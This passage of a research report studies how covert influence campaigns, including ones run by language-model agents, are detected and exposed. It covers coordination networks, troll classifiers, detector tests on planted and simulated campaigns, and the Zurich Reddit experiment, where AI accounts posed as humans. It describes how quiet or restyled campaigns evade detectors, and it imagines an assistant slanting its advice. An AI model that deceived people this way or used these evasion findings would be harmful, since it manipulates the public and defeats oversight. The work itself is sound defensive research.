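| Cat photo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An item's weight is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the total number of accounts divided by the number that reposted the item. With four accounts, an item that all four reposted gets log₂(4/4) = 0 and so doesn't affect the comparison, while an item that two reposted gets log₂(4/2) = 1.

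The cosine is a common measure of similarity. For each post, the investigator multiplies the two accounts' weighted entries, then adds up the results and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A's list has three entries of 1 and a length of √3, and B's has four entries of 1 and a length of 2. They share three entries, so their similarity is 3/(2√3), or 0.87. B and C share only the fundraiser and score 1/(2√5), or 0.22. Every other pair scores zero.

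Without the weights, C and D would have a similarity of 0.58, even though the only items they both reposted were the two that everyone reposted.

With a cutoff of 0.5, only the link between A and B remains, and those two accounts form a cluster for someone to inspect. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 also keeps the link between B and C, adding C to the cluster. C would then be in the same suspicious group as A only because of a village fundraiser, even though A and C share no rare posts.

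Pacheco and colleagues used this kind of calculation on 11,669 Twitter accounts that had retweeted messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria that was the target of disinformation. They required at least ten retweets per account and kept the strongest 0.5 percent of the links. Of the clusters they highlighted, one retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets and another retweeted messages opposing them. For tweets about the Hong Kong protests, they compared images instead of retweets and identified three suspicious clusters containing 315 accounts in total. These also included both supporters and opponents of the protests.

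They also checked whether the coordinated accounts looked like bots (accounts run by software). In two of the three datasets where they could check, most of the accounts had scores typical of humans. A search for automation alone would therefore have missed much of the coordination.

The choice of cutoff is a weak point in the method. Some links always rank in the strongest 0.5 percent, so the calculation will produce clusters even on a platform with no campaign. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect the clusters. They also propose shuffling the table at random many times to see how strong the links become by chance, which would give a proper statistical test, but they left this for future work.

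### Slow campaigns and shifting groups

Most versions of this method count two accounts as acting together only if they do the same thing within a set time window. The length of the window determines which campaigns investigators can find. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 known campaigns, linking accounts that reposted the same item within the same window.

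When short windows revealed a coordinated group, it was usually made up mostly of campaign accounts. For two of the campaigns, one tied to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and the other to Ghana and Nigeria, more than 80 percent of the short windows contained such a group. For an Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, hardly any did. Longer windows revealed slower coordination but also included more ordinary users who happened to repost the same things. Making the windows overlap did not consistently help.

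A slow campaign therefore has some advantage over a hasty one. Its accounts may perform as many actions and leave as many records, but investigators have to use a wider time window to connect the records and will flag more innocent people as a result.

Combining results from many time windows creates a different problem. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (Weber and Falzon, 2021) describes an example in which account A coordinates with B, and much later B coordinates with C for some other reason. Merging the two periods puts A and C in one community, even though they may have nothing to do with each other. Such accidental connections have more opportunities to arise in a longer record.

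Group membership also changes over time. In *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024), Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues examined Twitter activity in the month before the 2019 British election and the month before the 2020 American election. They compared the retweets of the one percent of users who retweeted most, using week-long windows that moved forward a day at a time. Earlier methods had combined the whole period into a single network.

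Most of the large coordinated communities were fairly unstable. One group of Labour supporters almost doubled in size in five days. A group of Hong Kong protesters who supported Donald Trump shrank by more than half its original size in the last couple of weeks before the American election. Some communities stayed about the same size while their membership changed, because they gained members about as fast as they lost them. In the British data, around half of the users stayed in one community throughout, compared with about 18 percent in most of the American communities. For most communities, the membership list from a single combined network poorly matched the actual membership in any given week.

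These were communities of people who behaved alike, and the study did not try to establish whether any of them was fake. Tardelli and colleagues tested the method on known fake accounts from an operation run by the government of Honduras in 2019. They scored how well it separated those accounts from genuine ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Following the groups over time scored 0.91 at best, compared with 0.82 for a single combined network that ignored time. With other window settings, following the groups scored as low as 0.75, worse than the single network. The researchers could pick the best settings because they already knew which accounts were fake, but an investigator facing a new campaign would have to guess which settings to use.

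Steady membership does not reliably mark a group as a covert operation, even though paid staff might be expected to turn up more consistently than real enthusiasts. One of the most stable communities in the British data consisted of activists protesting against a rise in the pension age for women born in the 1950s.

### Judging one account by its habits

All these methods need several accounts to compare. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tested whether an account's own habits could expose it. The study started from the 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency in its 2017 transparency report. Most had no visible activity left, and dropping those with fewer than ten recorded interactions left 99 "trolls", meaning people who run accounts to manipulate discussion. The study added 11,965 ordinary users from forums on news, politics and related subjects,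 for a dataset of more than 38 million actions between 2015 and 2018.

They described each user's history as a sequence of situations and choices. The 12 possible situations include having just received a reply that disagrees. The six choices are to start a thread, comment directly on someone's thread, wait for a reply, or reply to a comment with agreement, disagreement or neither. A table of 72 probabilities then summarizes each user, including, for example, the probability that the user starts a thread after meeting disagreement. They trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) to tell trolls' tables from those of ordinary users.

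For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on the text of the same users' posts. The behavioural method still depends partly on text, because it uses another language model to classify replies as agreeing or disagreeing.

The scores are macro-F1, which is calculated from recall and precision. Recall is the share of trolls that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are trolls. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary users, so a classifier cannot score well by recognising only one group. One of the behavioural models, using ten actions per user, had a recall of 88.8 percent and a precision of 91.2 percent for trolls, which gives an F1 of 90.0. Its F1 for ordinary users was 90.3, so its macro-F1 was about 90.2. Random guessing would score about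 50, because the researchers matched every troll with one ordinary user who had a history of the same length.

| Actions observed | Behaviour: macro-F1 | Text: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 94.9% | 91.2% |

The behaviour column shows the best result from three ways of estimating the 72 probabilities. Simple counting did best after three actions. On full histories, the best method trained one program to imitate the user and another to tell the imitation from the original.

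Three actions were enough for a high score because the trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while new users more often began by replying in an existing discussion. The difference persisted, with half of the trolls mostly starting threads and another 31 mostly commenting directly on other people's threads. The remaining 18 looked more like ordinary users but still started threads far more often.

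Longer records made these accounts easier to catch, but mainly through their text. The behavioural score rose by only 3.5 points between the third action and the end of the record. The text score rose by 17 points, nearly all of them in the first 50 actions. Investigators who can see only behaviour would therefore gain little by watching one of these accounts for a year instead of a week, while those who read its posts would gain more.

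After fifty actions, the classifier still got roughly one account in twenty wrong. Mistakes would have all but disappeared by then if every action had added independent evidence, as the slanted office assistant's recommendations did. Some of the errors may be due to the small sample, since each classifier learned from only about 66 trolls. But some accounts behaved like ordinary users, and a longer record of ordinary behaviour doesn't make an account look more suspicious. The models consistently missed three trolls, who mostly replied to other people and started relatively few threads. Schneider and colleagues read these accounts' posts and found no clear signs of state sponsorship. Reddit may have flagged the three by mistake, or identified them from private data such as login addresses. They could also have been cover accounts that the operators kept apart from their other work.

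The evidence is also weaker when an account began innocently. The researchers simulated accounts of 100 actions in which an ordinary user's behaviour gave way to a troll's, as might happen if someone took over the account. When the first 10 percent of the actions were innocent, the behavioural method scored 90.1 and the text method 88.1. When the first half were innocent, the scores were 86.1 and 86.6, and the behavioural results varied much more between trials. Both methods still worked fairly well, but the behavioural method no longer had an advantage.

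The results are impressive for such short records, but they come from favourable conditions. All 99 accounts date from 2015 to 2018 and were run by people at one organisation, who may have shared working habits. The classifier was trained on some of these accounts to find the others. A different operator, or an AI, might not start threads in the same way. Reddit had also already caught every account, so the test cannot show how well the method would find trolls that Reddit missed. "Early" here means early in the recorded life of one account. A campaign could have been running for years through other accounts before that one first posted.

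### Turning alarms into a case

Half of the users in each of these tests were trolls, but very few users on a real platform are, so the same detector would perform far worse there.

Suppose a platform has one million accounts and 1,000 of them are covert, ten times as many as in the earlier example. Suppose also that a detector has 95 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 95 percent of the covert accounts, and 99 percent specificity, meaning it clears 99 percent of the others.

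- Of the 1,000 covert accounts, it flags 950.
- Of the 999,000 ordinary accounts, it flags 1 percent, or 9,990.

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, or 8.7 percent, are covert. Reviewing every flagged account for ten minutes would take one person about 1,800 hours, most of a working year.

This imaginary detector is also much better than the real one. The behavioural model that caught 88.8 percent of trolls after ten actions wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary users. On the same platform, it would find 888 covert accounts and raise about 85,000 false alarms, so only around 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. The text model wrongly flagged about 17 percent of ordinary users. A flag from either model alone could not justify a ban, and Schneider and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to an analyst instead of enforcing automatically.

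Independent evidence from another observer can make a flagged account more likely to be covert than not. Covert accounts are 95 times as likely as ordinary ones to trigger the imaginary detector, so a flag moves the odds that an account is covert from 999 to one against to about ten to one against. If the platform's login records supplied a second, independent clue of the same strength, the odds would become about nine to one in favour. Running a similar detector on the same posts would add much less, because its result would not be independent of the first.

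Linking accounts into groups can help even more. Suppose investigators could sort the million accounts into groups of ten, with 100 groups made up entirely of covert accounts and 99,900 made up of ordinary ones, and acted only when the detector flagged at least five accounts in a group. They would find nearly all 100 covert groups. If false alarms occur independently across ordinary accounts, only about one innocent group in 40 million would reach five flags, so the investigators would almost certainly accuse none.

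In practice, false alarms are correlated. Members of a protest movement use the same hashtags, repost the same appeals and become active on the same day, so whatever makes a detector flag one of them will tend to make it flag the rest. Suppose that 200 of the innocent groups are protest networks or fan clubs whose members trigger the detector together. Investigators would then have about 300 suspicious groups, two thirds of them innocent. These mistakes are also worse than scattered ones, because a platform that acted on them would silence whole movements.

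This happens with real data. On one day before the 2018 American midterm elections, the largest coordinated group that Pacheco and colleagues found had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump. This app posted calls for stricter gun laws on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts met the method's definition of coordination, but they could well have belonged to real people who had signed up because they agreed. Two other accounts on the same day had both promoted a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group. Share buttons on news websites can also cause false alarms, because they produce identical messages for everyone who uses them.

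Public data can show that accounts act alike, but it often can't show whether their owners are lying about who they are. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same British election tweets as Tardelli and colleagues. It describes the accounts it studies as coordinated but does not call them inauthentic, because the data could not show whether they were.

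To settle that, investigators usually need evidence about who controls the accounts. In the Chinese campaigns of 2026, OpenAI noticed that accounts from two clusters on X had quoted the same post within a few hours. All of these accounts had been opened in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Public observers could have seen this too, and it would have justified suspicion. The Chinese-language requests for English posts, and one user's description of the accounts as a "water army" (a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform), made the case much stronger. Even so, OpenAI could not establish exactly which institution the operators belonged to.

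Grouping also requires a campaign to have enough accounts and activity to group. It suits operations that need volume to reach a large public, but is much less useful against a campaign aimed at one person or office. The supposed strangers who pressured the maintainer of xz wrote to a single mailing list, and a filter that required ten similar actions per account would probably have discarded them before the comparison began. An AI assistant that slanted its advice to a few executives would have no network of accounts to find. The evidence would be in private conversations that perhaps only the executives and the assistant's provider could read.

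## Testing detectors against campaigns run by language models

Researchers have tested the detectors for coordinated accounts mostly on campaigns that platforms had already caught, and people rather than AI systems ran most of those. A fair test requires ground truth, which means knowing for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, and researchers rarely know this. Telegram, a messaging service that carries much wartime news, does not publish data on the accounts it removes, according to *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026). Human judgement is a poor substitute. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which people who labelled spam bots by eye were right less than 24 percent of the time.

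Researchers can create ground truth by planting a campaign of their own in real data, simulating a whole platform, or secretly running a campaign on real people.

These tests matter because Schroeder and colleagues predicted in *Science* in January 2026 that groups of AI agents would get past detectors that look for accounts acting at the same moment. The agents may lack the suspicious similarity that detectors of coordination rely on, because each can have its own face, slang and posting rhythm. Each can also keep up its identity around the clock for long periods.

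### Planted campaigns on Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. The researchers then added fake channels, with posts written by a language model, to their copy of the data, but posted nothing to Telegram.

Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. It also pushed an invented story, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. Each channel pushed the story four times a day in loud campaigns and once a day in quiet ones. The researchers built 20 kinds of campaign, most with ten fake channels, and generated each kind three times.

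Five detectors then scored every channel's activity over two weeks. They looked for identical texts, identical links, posts made at the same time, similar wording and similar meaning. The meaning detector can match an English sentence with its Russian translation.

The scores in all but the last column of the table are AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each of these campaigns had ten fake channels and used no links.

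| Campaign | Identical text | Same moment | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Fake channels among the ten most suspicious by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, spread over hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Half English, half Russian, spread over hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 10 |
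| Reworded vague rumour, loud | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded vague rumour, quiet | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Vague rumour in each channel's own voice, loud | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Vague rumour in each channel's own voice, quiet | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

The prediction held for the older detectors. The search for identical text found only campaigns that copied text, and the timing detector worked only when the fake channels posted within five minutes of one another. The link detector, which the table leaves out, worked perfectly, but only when a campaign shared a link. Detection by similar wording was more robust, but its AUC fell to 0.63 for a campaign of five channels.

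The meaning detector did much better than the prediction suggested. It found every loud campaign, including those planted in the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when the real channels were busiest. Translation did not help campaigns evade it.

Posting less often removed nearly all the fake channels from the top ten. The quiet campaigns in the table differ from the loud ones directly above them only in posting the story once a day instead of four times. With up to 195 real channels in the data, even an AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 real channels, on average, outrank any given fake one. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find one fake. For the campaign in which each channel used its own voice, the analyst would usually find none.

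Monitoring channels for longer might not make a campaign much easier to detect. The detector divides the number of matching posts by the number of posts the channels publish, so a campaign that kept the same pace for two months would score about the same as it did after two weeks. Unlike Wald's test, the detector does not add up evidence as it arrives. A longer record would reduce the effect of chance matches, but some real channels resemble each other for lasting reasons, such as relying on the same news agencies. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested only two-week periods and note that longer ones might give different results.

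### Which real channels the detectors flagged

An investigator can catch more of a quiet campaign by lowering the threshold for suspicion, but this also raises more false alarms. For the quiet campaign written in each channel's own voice, catching eight of the ten fake channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6 percent of the real ones, or about 32 channels. For the loud campaigns, catching eight of ten meant wrongly flagging at most 0.3 percent of the real channels.

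The errors also fell unevenly across political perspectives. For the same quiet campaign, the meaning detector wrongly flagged:

- 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels
- 29 percent of aggregators, which collect reports from open sources
- 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran
- 16 percent of pro-Russian channels
- 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels
- none of the Israeli channels

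The wording detector had a different bias. During the war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 percent) and 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli sample was small, but a platform that acted on either detector's alarms would have silenced some political communities far more than others.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the false alarms to channels that repeat the same sources, including state-aligned outlets that echo one another. But the researchers know for certain only which channels they planted. Some of the real channels counted as innocent may have been coordinating in secret, in which case a few of them were flagged correctly.

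### When the background is simulated too

Planted channels cannot influence anyone, because the real messages around them are already fixed. To study a campaign that gets a response, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram. A language model wrote the posts for 100 channels, each based on a real channel's earlier posts, which reacted to real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels as their news. Without being told that a war had started, the simulated channels matched the daily rise and fall in posts about the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. But they understated the surge on the war's first day, when real posts about the conflict rose more than tenfold and simulated ones about twofold.

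Every detector failed inside this simulation. The meaning detector had found two kinds of loud campaign among real channels with few or no errors, but in the simulation its AUC for them was between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80 percent of the fake channels, it also had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 other channels.

The main reason was that the simulated channels were too similar, since they all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. With no campaign present, the typical simulated channel had a similarity score of 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the typical real channel, so the whole population already looked like a campaign. The fake channels also published about 45 cover posts a day, up from ten in the first test, which diluted their story.

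Campaigns were harder to single out when they succeeded in spreading their story. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some ordinary simulated channels follow the fake ones, between 10 and 15 channels in each run began to repeat the campaign's story in their own words. The meaning detector then flagged many of these as members of the campaign. An investigator on a real platform could make the same mistake with people a campaign had persuaded.

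These failures are weak evidence about how detectors perform on Telegram today, but they are a serious problem for using simulation to test detectors. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms of AI agents behave. Even if a simulation shows what the agents do, it could badly misrepresent how much they stand out. *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng, Carley and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated networks of AI-run accounts with real data and found that the simulated accounts differed from both real bots and real people in their language and connections. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) tries to make a simulation more realistic by feeding it live posts from the social network Bluesky while keeping the AI agents away from real users.

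If more people write their posts with language models, real channels might grow as alike as the simulated ones. Detectors that compare meaning would then lose the contrast they depend on.

### Watching what accounts do together

Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms should monitor how accounts coordinate instead of judging the content of their posts, so nobody has to decide which political claims are true. They want regulators to consider requiring continuous monitoring with public audits, because fake accounts can raise the engagement that platforms earn money from. They do not expect monitoring to be foolproof, since swarms could learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements. They aim to make campaigns more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered.

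BotSim gives this argument some support. Qiao and colleagues took the records of 1,907 real Reddit users and added 1,000 accounts run by a language model, meant to spread disinformation on news forums while also joining ordinary discussion. A detector that used only the text classified 50.8 percent of accounts correctly, less than the 66 percent it would have got right by calling every account human. The best detector, which also used the network of replies between accounts, reached 89.9 percent.

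Qiao and colleagues' best detector scored higher on the AI-run accounts than on three of the four older bot collections on which they could test it, despite their conclusion that detectors that work on older collections do worse on AI-run accounts. Its success may come partly from how they built the data. The real users had written their comments before the bots existed and so could never reply to one, which may have made the bots' position in the network unusually easy to recognise.

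*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025, accepted for the Web Conference 2026) reports another simulation, which tested whether AI agents coordinate when no person directs them. The researchers put 50 agents on an imitation of the platform X. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In one condition the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held regular strategy discussions as well. The researchers ran each condition three times.

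| Signal | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Density of links among operators (1 = every possible link) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what accounts reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Operators who knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as those who held strategy discussions. In the goal-only condition, which is more relevant to detection, operators did not know who else was in the campaign, yet 82 percent of their reposts were of one another's posts, compared with about 18 percent if they had picked accounts at random.

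It is less clear how much of the rest arose without human direction. Orlando and colleagues write that they gave the operators no guidelines on coordination, but according to their appendix, the instructions for the teammate condition included explicit guidelines. Some of the similarity between the operators' posts must also come from their shared model and nearly identical instructions, whereas each ordinary user had an individual profile drawn from a real Twitter account.

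Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents. The researchers think platforms could detect such joint behaviour even when each post looks genuine. That is plausible for these operators, whose task did not include hiding. The study measured signals a detector might use, but did not test whether a detector could identify the operators.

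The largest of these simulations did not test detection either. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns from reconnaissance to evaluation, with 1,000 operators among 10,000 "civilians" in the main runs and ten times as many of each in a trial of scale. The researchers measured which civilians saw the campaign's posts and how far their simulated beliefs moved, compared with runs that had no operators. About half of the civilians had some contact with an operator. In a campaign meant to lower trust in public institutions, trust fell by an extra 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, though the researchers chose the formula that determined how much each post could change a belief. The operators scored 1.000 for coordinated posting in every campaign run, but the paper gives no comparable score for civilians, so this does not show that the operators would have stood out.

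There is therefore good reason to watch for coordination, and investigators can do so without judging whether a claim is true. But they may still need to compare what accounts are claiming. In the Telegram test, the signals that ignored what posts meant failed once a campaign stopped copying, posting in unison and sharing links. The meaning detector succeeded because it analyzed what the posts said.

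### Four months on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich carried out the live test from November 2024 to March 2025, using AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that the accounts replied to 1,061 posts and that a researcher reviewed every comment first. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas.

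The comments were persuasive. In the team's analysis of 478 posts, 17 percent of the AI's comments earned a delta when the model was given only the post, and 18 percent did when it was also given a guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. The figure for ordinary users was 3 percent.

According to the summary, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The team wrote this while the experiment was still running, and it is evidence only of what users said openly. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that the forum has extensive rules to keep discussion civil, which may have discouraged accusations.

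Reddit's own systems did better than its users at detecting the accounts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, though the order of events is somewhat unclear. The reason the other 13 stayed up is unknown. Catching 62 percent is respectable, given that people apparently took the accounts for human. But there is no sign that Reddit linked the accounts or realised that they belonged to an experiment.

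Ho (2025) reports that the researchers themselves notified the forum's moderators as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, and the moderators told the members in late April 2025. Had the team kept quiet, the public might never have learned of the experiment. Some of the accounts had posed as rape survivors or trauma workers. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, and 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the results will not be published and that Reddit was considering legal action. After that reaction, few universities are likely to approve another test of this kind.

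### Loud and quiet campaigns

The Zurich accounts were less active than the quietest campaign on Telegram, each averaging about three comments a week. They also had no common message, because each comment argued against whatever opinion its target had just posted, so a detector that compared the comments' meaning would have found little similarity. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people notice an AI in conversation, but a weak test of whether they would notice a campaign with a single aim, because such a campaign would have to repeat itself at least a little.

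Staying quiet limits how often a campaign can repeat its story. A loud Telegram campaign of ten channels pushed its story 560 times in two weeks, and a quiet one 140 times. Whether that matters depends on the campaign's goal. Moving public opinion takes many messages or many accounts, and the Telegram results suggest that someone who compares meanings across channels has a good chance of finding such a campaign. Winning over a particular person takes far fewer messages. About one in 13 of the Zurich comments earned a delta, so an account does not have to post much to change some minds.

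None of these studies varied how long a campaign ran while keeping its pace the same. They therefore cannot confirm the square-root law, under which a campaign must do less each day to stay hidden for longer. They also do not show that a quiet campaign will eventually be detected. The evidence that louder campaigns are easier to find is strong, at least for campaigns spread over many channels, but the hopeful argument also depends on longer campaigns being easier to find.

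Detection rates for real campaigns could be higher or lower than those on Telegram. The planted channels were new and did not react to being watched, whereas a real operation might use old accounts and adapt. But Antonakaki and Ioannidis worked only with public messages, while a platform can also see logins and devices.

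## Estimating how long campaigns run before exposure

Real-world campaigns give the most direct evidence of how long detection takes, because their operators had real audiences and reasons to hide. Some ran for years. But the estimate can vary greatly depending on which start and end dates an investigator chooses.

### When to start and stop the clock

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news websites that a French digital advertising agency set up to look like independent local newsrooms. The agency used Claude to write articles and rewrite real journalism with opposite slants for different audiences. Most of the X accounts that promoted the sites date from June and July 2025. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other,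 and Anthropic detected signs of coordination.

By that measure, the campaign stayed hidden for two to three months. But the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so at least eleven more weeks passed before the ban. The public learned about the network in September 2026, 14 or 15 months after it started. Anthropic calls the disruption early. It was early in terms of audience, because most of the network's articles, which numbered at least 8,913, had drawn little response from real readers.

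The start date can be just as uncertain. The International Burke Institute presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the institute's website dates from February 2025, and people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote it. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez checked archived copies of the site and found nothing published before October 2025. OpenAI exposed the campaign in August 2026, so it had been running for 18 months or about ten, depending on which date counts as the start.

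The table below shows the time from each campaign's first known activity to its public exposure. Where possible, it also gives the campaign's category on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe how far a campaign spread beyond its own accounts. In Category One, the content stayed in one community on one platform. In Category Three, it appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. Category Four campaigns got into established media, and those in the top categories drew broad public attention or affected policy.

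| Campaign | First known activity | Exposed | Time hidden | Reach | What led to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | May 2022 | September 2022 | 4 months | Many fake pages, little engagement | Copies of real news websites |
| Dark Clark | By March 2026 | October 2026 | At least 7 months | Category Five | Operators' use of ChatGPT |
| About 70 fake news sites | June–July 2025 | September 2026 | 14–15 months | Category Two | Near-identical articles within three minutes |
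| Bogus Bylines | July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 months | Category Four | Operators' use of ChatGPT |
| International Burke Institute | February 2025 | August 2026 | 18 months | Low Category Three | AI-generated social media posts |
| xz attack | October 2021 | March 2024 | 29 months | One maintainer | Slow logins caused by the backdoor |
| Pro-Western network | October 2017 | August 2022 | Almost 5 years | 0.49 likes per tweet | Investigations by Twitter and Meta |
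| Secondary Infektion | January 2014 | May 2019 | Over 5 years | Almost none before exposure | 16 accounts found by Facebook |
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | June 1950 | April 1966 | Almost 16 years | Magazines and conferences worldwide | Payments through foundations |

### What gave each campaign away

Most of these campaigns seem to have come to light mainly because of something other than their length and the long record they left, contrary to the hopeful argument.

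The 70 news sites were exposed because they published too much at once, a mistake they could have made in their first week. Andres Freund found the xz backdoor because he noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then, Jia Tan had spent 28 months gaining access and trust without arousing suspicion, while the malicious code had been public for about five weeks.

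Dark Clark is OpenAI's name for a Russian operation in Latin America, which it described alongside the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, adds that these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation. This led OpenAI to conclude that the operators probably controlled the centre, whose ownership they had hidden from its staff.

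People had noticed some of Dark Clark's individual fakes months earlier. In March 2026 fact-checkers reported on a video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May a fake recording suggested that Bolivia was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government denied it. Nobody had previously attributed the campaigns to Russia (Huo 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). Fact-checkers and officials could show that a recording was false without learning who had made it or what else the same people were doing.

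Secondary Infektion, another Russian operation, used forged documents and invented stories to turn Western countries against one another and against Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Secondary Infektion* (2020) reports that Facebook removed 16 fake accounts in May 2019, and that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab used those to find scores more on over 30 platforms. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020) then traced at least 2,500 items on more than 300 platforms, going back to January 2014. This long record was very useful once researchers knew of the operation, because it gave them many examples of its habits to search for, but it had not led anyone to the operation in the previous five years.

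The pro-Western network left an even clearer pattern. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) divides it into four groups, aimed at Afghanistan, Central Asia, Iran and the Middle East. In three of the four, the accounts almost always posted in the first second of a minute. Someone posting by hand would do that about one time in 60. The chance of doing it ten times in a row is less than one in 600 quadrillion, so ten such posts were enough to show that software scheduled them.

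This pattern alone does not prove deception, because ordinary businesses schedule their posts too. But investigators could have seen it within days, and the accounts survived for years. Twitter and Meta did not share the technical details of how they found the accounts. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory note that, with few exceptions, researchers had studied operations linked to authoritarian governments such as those of Russia, China and Iran. Some of the five years may therefore be due more to where investigators were looking than to how well the operators hid.

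The campaign whose length probably contributed most to its exposure was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist organisation of writers and scholars founded in West Berlin in 1950. It published magazines such as *Encounter* and held conferences around the world, and the CIA secretly paid for much of this through charitable foundations. In 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, publicly named several that had passed on CIA money. The New York Times linked the agency to the Congress in April 1966, and Thomas Braden, a former CIA official who had supervised the programme, confirmed the link in a magazine article the following year. Years of payments to many organisations had left records that allowed one discovery to lead to others, although Patman was investigating taxes rather than propaganda when he found the CIA money.

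A campaign's length may matter even if each exposure looks like bad luck. If every campaign faced the same constant risk of a slip, longer campaigns would still be caught more often. To find out whether the risk rises or falls with age, researchers would need to know how many campaigns of each age were still hidden when one was exposed, but they know only about the exposed campaigns.

### Outside tips and internal detection

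Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations, including the 70 news sites. Anthropic began investigating two of the operations after outside tips and found the other seven through its own detection systems or investigations.

| Operation | What started the investigation | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
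| Domestic political campaign in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| About 70 fake news sites | Internal | Two |
| Election manipulation platform for Malaysia | Internal | Two |
| Production desks for Russian state media | Internal | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned operations | Internal | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal | Three |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | Internal | Two |
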